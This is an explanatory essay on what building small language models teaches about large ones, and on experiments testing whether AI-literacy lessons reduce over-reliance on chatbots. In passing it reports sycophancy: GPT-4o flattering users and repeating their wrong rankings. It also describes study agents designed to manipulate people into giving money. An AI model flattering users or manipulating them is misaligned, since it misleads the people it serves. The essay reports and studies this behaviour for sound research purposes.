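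Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether Shen and Tamkin's study proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The study doesn't show that AI made participants slower, and it tested them on only one library, about an hour after they first saw it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that work on their own to harm learning more than a chat window does, because an agent's users don't have to think about what to ask, but the study didn't test this.

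It seems reasonable for people learning about language models to let an agent write the program if they keep the parts that require thought. They can work out the first loss before running the code, as in the microgpt example, or predict what will happen if they remove the position table and then try it. They could also ask the agent to hide a bug for them to find. Otherwise, they will have a working model but may have little to say about how it works, like the microgpt commenter who left the writing to an agent. Even learners who plan to do this work themselves may not stick to the plan. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

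### From 768 numbers to 12,288

Liang wants students to learn mechanics, mindset and intuitions, and according to *CS336 Lecture 1*, mostly the first two carry over from small models to large ones. Intuitions carry over less well because the right choices vary with scale (Coconote, *CS 336 Language Models Overview*, 2025). For example, attention works the same way in a small model as in a large one but takes up a very different share of the computation.

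Take one layer of a standard model with vectors of length d, reading a text of n tokens. For each token, producing the query, key and value and combining the results of the heads takes 4d² multiplications. The small two-layer network that follows is usually four times as wide in the middle, and takes 8d². Comparing the token's query with n keys takes n × d, and averaging n values takes another n × d. (This counts every position, as simple code does, although a token only needs the earlier ones.) The comparing and averaging therefore make up

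2nd ÷ (2nd + 12d²) = n ÷ (n + 6d)

of the layer's arithmetic.

| Model | Vector length d | Tokens n | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 16 | 16 | 14% |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1,024 | 18% |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 2,048 | 2.7% |
| A model as wide as GPT-3 with a million-token text | 12,288 | 1,000,000 | 93% |

*Study Notes*, a series of posts on CS336, makes this count for the GPT-2 family. A student who does the same for GPT-2 small might conclude that attention scores are a good place to save arithmetic. But in GPT-3, removing them would save less than 3% of the arithmetic in each layer. With a million tokens, they would be nearly all of it, which is one reason developers of models for long texts use kinds of attention that need less arithmetic, such as restricting most layers to nearby tokens. The student's intuition fails at one size and holds again at another, while the formula, which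 is part of the mechanics, works in every row as long as the model has the standard design.

Counting a model's arithmetic correctly isn't enough to predict its running time, which also depends on how the chip moves data. Large models also use techniques that a laptop model never needs, such as splitting one layer across several chips. Building microgpt therefore teaches only some of the mechanics of large models.

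Mindset is easy to explain but hard to feel at a small scale. According to Summify's *Stanford CS336 Language Modeling from Scratch*, a summary of Liang's 2026 lecture, training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so a 5% saving would be worth more than $5 million. The same percentage saving would have cut the home student's GPU bill by about $18.

### Abilities that small models don't have

Some methods are missing from small models because they wouldn't work there. Durrett tells students that many of the methods in today's language models "only make sense and only work because the models are so big". The classic example is giving a model a few solved examples in the prompt. In 2020, GPT-3 could often pick up a task this way. Someone who had built only microgpt would have no reason to expect this, because a model that has learned only to spell names can't do it.

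In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, including some kinds of arithmetic, and called them emergent. If they are right, a small model gives no warning of what a larger one will do. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts. Its score is then

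p¹⁰

If a model has probability p of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10. As p rises steadily with size from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 11%, 35% and 90%. On a graph of these scores the ability seems to appear suddenly, but counting correct digits would have shown the gradual improvement.

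Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, holds that overall accuracy improves smoothly, though accuracy on a single task may jump. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum over many skills, such as grammar, most of which have little weight. If arithmetic made up 0.1% of the text, a jump from 0% to 90% on it would raise overall accuracy by 0.09 percentage points, too little to notice. This is compatible with much of what Schaeffer and colleagues say. They are right that scores with partial credit can reveal progress that all-or-nothing scores hide, but a user who needs a whole ten-digit number gets no benefit from a model that gets eight of the digits right.

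The dispute matters less to someone with a single small model than to a company with a series of them. If p is 0.5, a student who asks 200 of these questions will probably see no correct answers, and can't tell from that whether a slightly larger model would have the ability or no larger model would. A company can score each digit, plot the scores for several model sizes and extend the curve to larger ones, provided it knows which ability to look for.

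Small models can also do more than people expect if their data is simple. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models with fewer than ten million weights to write coherent English by giving them only short stories in words a small child would know. So when a home-made model writes nonsense, its size may be only part of the reason.

### What post-training adds

Microgpt, like most first models that students build, is only pretrained. Much of what people notice about a chatbot, including the flattery and the goblins described earlier, comes from later stages of training.

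Post-training also changes what the model's probabilities mean. In pretraining, a probability of 0.44 for "all" estimates how often that word would come next in real text. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earned a reward, whether or not people often write it. *CS336* describes this as a move from imitation to optimisation, after which the model is no longer a model of some body of text. The small model never went through this stage, so its builder would be wrong to explain everything a chatbot writes as "what usually comes next on the internet".

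People can learn the mechanics of this stage by programming it too. CS336 teaches a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to one problem and the program compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one answer in eight is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The original method also divides each answer's effect by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. As *CS336* explains, this tends to make outputs longer, especially when the model can't find the right answer. A student who has written the code for that division has a good explanation for why a model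 might give long answers to problems it can't solve, though companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to know whether it applies to a given chatbot.

The formula also shows why a very small model is little use for this exercise. If all eight answers are wrong, their scores all equal the group average, so the program has nothing to reinforce. A model has to solve some problems, by luck or skill, before rewards can improve it. That may be why the 2025 course had students apply the method to a model that Alibaba had already trained on mathematics. Karpathy's nanochat avoids this problem because it is large enough to hold a conversation. But a student's model has no users to rate it, so students can't reproduce the reward based on ChatGPT users' ratings that was part of what made GPT-4o flatter people.

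## Experiments on whether knowing how a system works improves its use

Building a small model can teach someone a great deal without making them better at using a chatbot. Psychologists studied a simpler version of this problem in the early 1980s by teaching people to operate unfamiliar devices with or without an explanation of what was inside.

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, point out that people have two strong and opposite intuitions. One is that knowing how a machine works must help in using it. The other is that this knowledge hardly matters, since almost everyone can make a telephone call and very few people know how the telephone system works.

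### The phaser bank

Kieras and Bovair taught forty people to make a light flash on a small control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The participants learned ten procedures, two for normal conditions and eight for malfunctions. For some malfunctions, the correct response was to report that the light would not flash. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a description of the panel as the weapons control of the starship *Enterprise* from *Star Trek*, then had the same training in the procedures. In that description, power flows through a booster into a main and a secondary accumulator, the knob selects one of them, and a button sends its energy to the phasers.

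The people who knew the story took 194 seconds on average to learn a procedure, compared with 270 seconds for the rote group. A week later they carried out 79% of the procedures correctly, compared with 71% for the rote group. The difference was much larger for shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had made some procedures needlessly long. For example, if the booster's light stayed off when the power came on, pressing the buttons was pointless, but the official procedure still included it. After a week, people who knew the story took a shortcut 48% of the time when there was one, while the rote group did so 16% of the time.

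However, people spent 1,141 seconds learning the story, and it saved them only about 760 seconds of training. The rote group made more errors overall, but people who knew the story were more likely to decide wrongly that the panel couldn't work and not try the button at all. By my count from the percentages in the report, they did this about 49 times, compared with about 15 times for the rote group.

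In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures while thinking aloud. The five who knew the story took an average of 7.4 actions to first make the light flash, using a route that needed at least 7. Four of the others took an average of 26 actions to find a route that needed only 5. When the malfunctions began, people without the story needed 23.1 actions per problem, compared with 9.2 for people with it. By their third round, the people without the story needed only 8.2, about as few as the others. They had learned the same procedures by trial and error, but much more slowly.

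Kieras and Bovair conclude that knowing how a device works helps only if people can use that knowledge to infer what to do. The knowledge doesn't have to be deep or even true. Participants were told about accumulators, but the panel had none, and a laboratory computer read the switches and controlled the lights. The explanation still helped because it correctly described which control affected what. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras adds that information about a system's overall function, or the principles behind it, is not important for inferring what to do.

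### Unfamiliar sums

*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review published by the US National Academies, describes a similar experiment in which Halasz and Moran taught students to use a calculator. Some students learned step-by-step actions for standard calculations. Others also learned how the calculator stored numbers, including its stack, a pile of numbers waiting for use. The two groups did equally well on standard problems, but the students who knew about the stack did better on new ones.

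Knowing how a system works might help people use it for tasks they haven't been taught. To add 3 and 4 on a typical stack calculator, a person enters both numbers and then presses the plus key, which replaces them with 7. To calculate (3 + 4) × (5 + 6), someone who knows only these steps may write down the 7 and start again, but someone who knows about the stack can work out that the 7 will stay on it, below the new numbers, while the calculator adds 5 and 6, and that pressing the multiplication key will then give 77.

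But a model doesn't help with every new problem. The review also describes an experiment by Schlager and Ogden, who taught people to search a database. Both a model of the system and a set of methods sped up learning for the kinds of search they covered, but people had difficulty when a search didn't fit what they had learned. According to the review, the benefits of teaching such models are unclear.

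Some facts about language models clearly pass Kieras and Bovair's test. Anyone who knows that the software resends the whole conversation at every turn can infer that a new chat will be cheaper. Knowing that a model predicts one token at a time is less useful. It implies that a fluent answer may be wrong, but not which answer is wrong, and a chatbot doesn't signal when it has invented something such as a dissertation title. If the device studies are a good guide, a general explanation of language models shouldn't help people much in spotting false answers. Most chatbot trials have tested something close to this prediction.

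### A short text about ChatGPT

These trials need to measure both over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance, which is rejecting a correct one. If they measured only over-reliance, someone who rejected every answer would get a perfect score.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text that explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token. The text also described ChatGPT's main risks and limitations, gave examples of hallucinations and included advice on using it well. The other seventeen read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. All the students then saw eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and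 decided whether to use each solution. Four of the solutions were right and four were wrong.

| | Read the explanation | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected a right answer (under-reliance) | 37% | 19% |

The difference in over-reliance could easily be chance. With so few students, the true effect of the text could plausibly be anything from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. The rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. On these figures, the text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without making them clearly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They also rated their knowledge of how ChatGPT works more highly than the other group did.

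Rejecting a wrong answer also didn't usually lead students to the correct one. Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the correct answer 22 times, or 32%. Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer from the choices, leaving four options, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Knowing when to distrust a chatbot is much more useful to someone who can find the answer another way.

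In ordinary use, much less than half of a good chatbot's answers are likely to be wrong, and this matters a great deal for whether such a lesson is worthwhile. If a share e of the answers is wrong, the share of bad decisions is

e × over-reliance + (1 − e) × under-reliance

When half the answers were wrong, as in the experiment, students who read the explanation made bad decisions 43% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the others. If only 5% of answers were wrong and the students behaved the same way, the rates would be 37% and 21%. The explanation would reduce the number of bad decisions only if more than 71% of the answers were wrong. Accepting a wrong answer can do more harm than rejecting a right one, but at an error rate of 5%, it would have to be about 47 times as harmful for the explanation to help overall. These figures treat the uncertain difference in over-reliance as real, which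 favours the explanation. Rejecting an answer may do little harm if the person then checks it, but a lesson that makes people distrust everything a little more becomes harder to justify as models improve.

### Machines, tools and companions

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos of under five minutes, based on Dennett's three stances. One explained how language models generate text, one described what they are useful for, and one presented them as possible companions. In the experiment on reliance, 604 people watched one of these videos or none. They then answered eight two-choice factual questions after seeing a response from an invented language model called Theta.

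The videos made almost no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was 75% of the time after the video on the mechanism and 76% with no video. But the video on the mechanism did have an effect when Theta's responses contradicted themselves. People who had seen it agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory responses and 87% of the others, a gap of 30 points, compared with an average gap of 23 points across all four groups.

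This suspicion is more useful than the kind Puppart and Aru found, because people were responding to something visible in the answer. But Theta's wrong answers often had no such sign. People agreed with Theta slightly more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), though the difference may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues chose obscure questions so that people would seldom know the answers. They also made right and wrong answers contradict themselves equally often, so noticing a contradiction didn't help people choose the right answer. With a real chatbot, a contradiction probably is some evidence of a mistake, so the extra caution might help, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

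### A workshop with practice

Explanation may work better when people also practise applying it. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged about 13 to 15 in a French school. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Then, for each task, they worked in small groups to predict whether a given prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, try it, judge the result and change the prompt if necessary.

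Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who hadn't. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Pupils who hadn't attended scored an average of 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt with their own, while those who had attended scored no lower.

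The effect on the final answers was modest, with workshop pupils averaging 11.4 out of 20 and the others 10.3. The comparison is also weaker than in a randomised trial because Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the 76 who remained may have been keener or better at science than the 40 in the other group. Even if the workshop caused the whole difference, the trial can't show whether pupils needed to hear how a language model works or would have done as well with two hours of practice, because the other group had no alternative lesson.

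*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) came closer to separating different kinds of advice. In the study, 60 people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final version. GPT-4o tended to repeat people's mistakes. The more wrong items someone had chosen at first, the more wrong items its advice contained.

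Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned this tendency to agree with users. One group then got general tips on writing prompts, while the other learned more about sycophancy and how to counter it, for instance by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. After this, GPT-4o was much less likely to put the second group's wrong items exactly where those people had put them, with the odds falling to about a quarter of what the first group's results would predict. But GPT-4o still repeated about as many wrong items overall, and the second group's final rankings were no more accurate than the first group's.

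The advice to leave one's own guess out of the prompt follows directly from how a model works. Everything in the conversation is part of the model's input, so a wrong ranking can affect the output even if the model has no tendency to please the user. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the repetition. A user who knew how the input works might have thought of the advice unaided, but the trial didn't test this because it also gave people the advice.

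### Playing the part of a model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to having people build a model. The paper's tutorial has people play the part of a model through three stages of training. In the first, pretraining, they choose the next token. In the second, they answer questions by imitating examples, and in the third, they pick the better of two acceptable responses according to a reward. A wrong choice raises the "loss" shown on the screen. People write no code and train no real model, so the tutorial is simpler than the web page that Pope and Tedre's students used.

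Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 people to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to an AI agent that tried to influence them. Some agents asked for a donation to Save the Children, some tried to get money for no particular cause, and some recommended a hotel. The odds that an agent succeeded were 42% lower for people who had done the tutorial.

That isn't the same as persuading 42% fewer people. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If an agent would normally persuade 50 people in 100, the odds are 1. Lowering them to 0.58 means that it persuades p people in 100, where

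p ÷ (100 − p) = 0.58, so p ≈ 37

The effect would then be 13 people in 100, or about a quarter of those it would have persuaded. The true reduction in the odds is also uncertain and could plausibly be anything from 1% to 66%.

Besides explaining training, the tutorial gave examples of manipulation, had people write persuasive messages about losing weight, and showed how models use emotional appeals and personal details. The history video presumably taught none of this. People may have resisted the agents because they recognised these techniques. If so, a lesson on persuasion that didn't mention tokens or rewards might have worked just as well.

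The agents also had less success in all three situations, including the request for a real charity. The payments are weak evidence that this was partly good judgment and not just general suspicion. Among people the agent persuaded, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity than the others did ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the agent with no cause ($43 against $61). However, these averages leave out everyone who refused, so the givers in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

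### Doctors with 20 hours of training

Most of these lessons lasted minutes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial with 44 doctors from several institutions in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice, a form of over-reliance.

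Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference sources and optional advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice. Three assessors, who didn't know which advice a doctor had received, marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. Doctors with correct advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points.

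So 20 hours of training didn't make these doctors immune to bad advice, though it may still have helped them a great deal. The trial compared good advice with bad advice, and all the doctors had the training, so there is no way to tell how untrained doctors would have done. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial, in which all 60 doctors had also been trained in AI.

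Unlike many of Puppart and Aru's students, who couldn't solve the puzzles themselves, the doctors were qualified to diagnose patients and had other sources available, but they still scored lower when the advice was wrong. The drop might be larger in a busy clinic, because checking takes time, or smaller, because a doctor there can examine the patient.

### Telling people where a system fails

Another approach is to tell people how a system behaves but not how it works. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. They told participants how well the AI performed on particular groups of cases. These descriptions could make people's final decisions more accurate by helping them notice the AI's mistakes and by leading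 them to rely on it more where it performed well.

The text about ChatGPT lacked that second effect. A statement like "language models sometimes make things up" applies equally to every answer. Suppose instead that a doctor knows a chatbot is right about 98% of adult doses but only 80% of children's (these numbers are invented). The doctor can then check the children's doses and spend less time on the rest. In Kieras and Bovair's terms, the doctor can infer what to do. The doctor also avoids guessing from one good answer that the chatbot will do well on a different kind of question, which misled people in Vafa and colleagues' study.

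Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text warning people that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data significantly reduced over-reliance. The warning covers how such systems are made as well as how they behave, and people can use it to judge when to be careful. They also cite a five-minute text on AI by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, so short explanations sometimes work. Neither experiment used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust language models differently from the simulated systems in earlier research.

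A system can also show people how uncertain a particular answer is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which this helped people recognise unreliable advice and rely on it less. Explanations of individual answers have had conflicting effects. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which they increased reliance, perhaps because a fluent explanation makes wrong answers as well as right ones more convincing.

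Information about behaviour also has drawbacks. Somebody has to test the system on cases like the user's, and a new release can make the results out of date, as OpenAI's and Google's did several times in the autumn of 2026. Warnings also depend on the method that decides when to give them. If that method misses a wrong answer, people may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the answer is right.

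### Knowing more and feeling surer

Knowledge of AI could also make people overconfident. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people, half of them using ChatGPT, worked on reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT improved its users' scores, but they overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers promised extra pay for an accurate estimate. People who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated by more. Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, and many pasted in the problem and accepted the answer.

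Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, found it surprising that AI-literate users judged their own performance less accurately. But the experiments measured literacy by people's own ratings and didn't teach it. Someone who is generally confident will tend to rate both their knowledge of AI and their test performance highly, so the result doesn't show that learning how ChatGPT works makes anyone overconfident. It does cast doubt on using self-rating questionnaires to find out who can use a chatbot well. So does Clerc and colleagues' finding that pupils' ratings of their own experience with AI were unrelated to their scores.

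Other surveys have found the opposite pattern. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) reports that students who depended heavily on language models tended to have more faith in their own abilities, and that this tendency was weaker among those with higher AI literacy. This moderating effect accounted for less than 1% of the variation between students. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study of clinicians in which those who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar". Doctors who know about machine learning may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how recently they trained. None of these surveys can replace an experiment that teaches some people about AI and not others.

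### What a trial of building would need

None of these trials tested people who had built a language model. Chen and colleagues went the other way in the first of their two experiments and screened out anyone with a background in computing. It is also hard to tell from the trials which part of a lesson made the difference, because that depends on what the comparison group received:

| Trial | What the comparison group received | AI system |
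|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | A general introduction to ChatGPT | GPT-4o |
| Chen and colleagues | No video, or a video about tools or companions | An invented model |
| Clerc and colleagues | No workshop | Mostly GPT-4o mini |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | General tips on prompts | GPT-4o |
| Fan and colleagues | A video on the history of AI | GPT-4o |
| Qazi and colleagues | The same training, with correct advice | GPT-4o |

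Only Chen and colleagues compared an explanation of the mechanism with lessons of the same length and style on another topic, and they found no overall effect on reliance. The systems studied are also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and newer models make fewer of the mistakes that people could catch on their own. The remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would make general vigilance less useful and specific warnings more useful.

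A trial of building would also have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, each needs roughly

16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

people. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, the standard deviation of over-reliance was about 29 points and the difference 7 points. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take more than 250 students per group, and they had 19 and 17. Recruiting 500 people to read a text for four minutes is easy enough. Asking half of them to spend even 20 hours building a model, and the other half 20 hours on good explanations, would mean 10,000 hours of work, and many would drop out. The people who finished the building course would probably be keener on computers than those who finished the reading, which would spoil the comparison.

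The choice of tasks matters as much. Nearly all these trials measured whether people accept bad answers or advice, and the device studies give little reason to expect knowledge of the mechanism to help much with that. It should help more when the mechanism implies what to do, so a lesson about how models are made, or an afternoon with microgpt, has its best chance of making a difference on problems of that kind. A trial could give people a long chat in which the model no longer follows the first instruction, a bill that has risen for no obvious reason, or a question whose answer changed after the model's training ended, and see who works out the cause.
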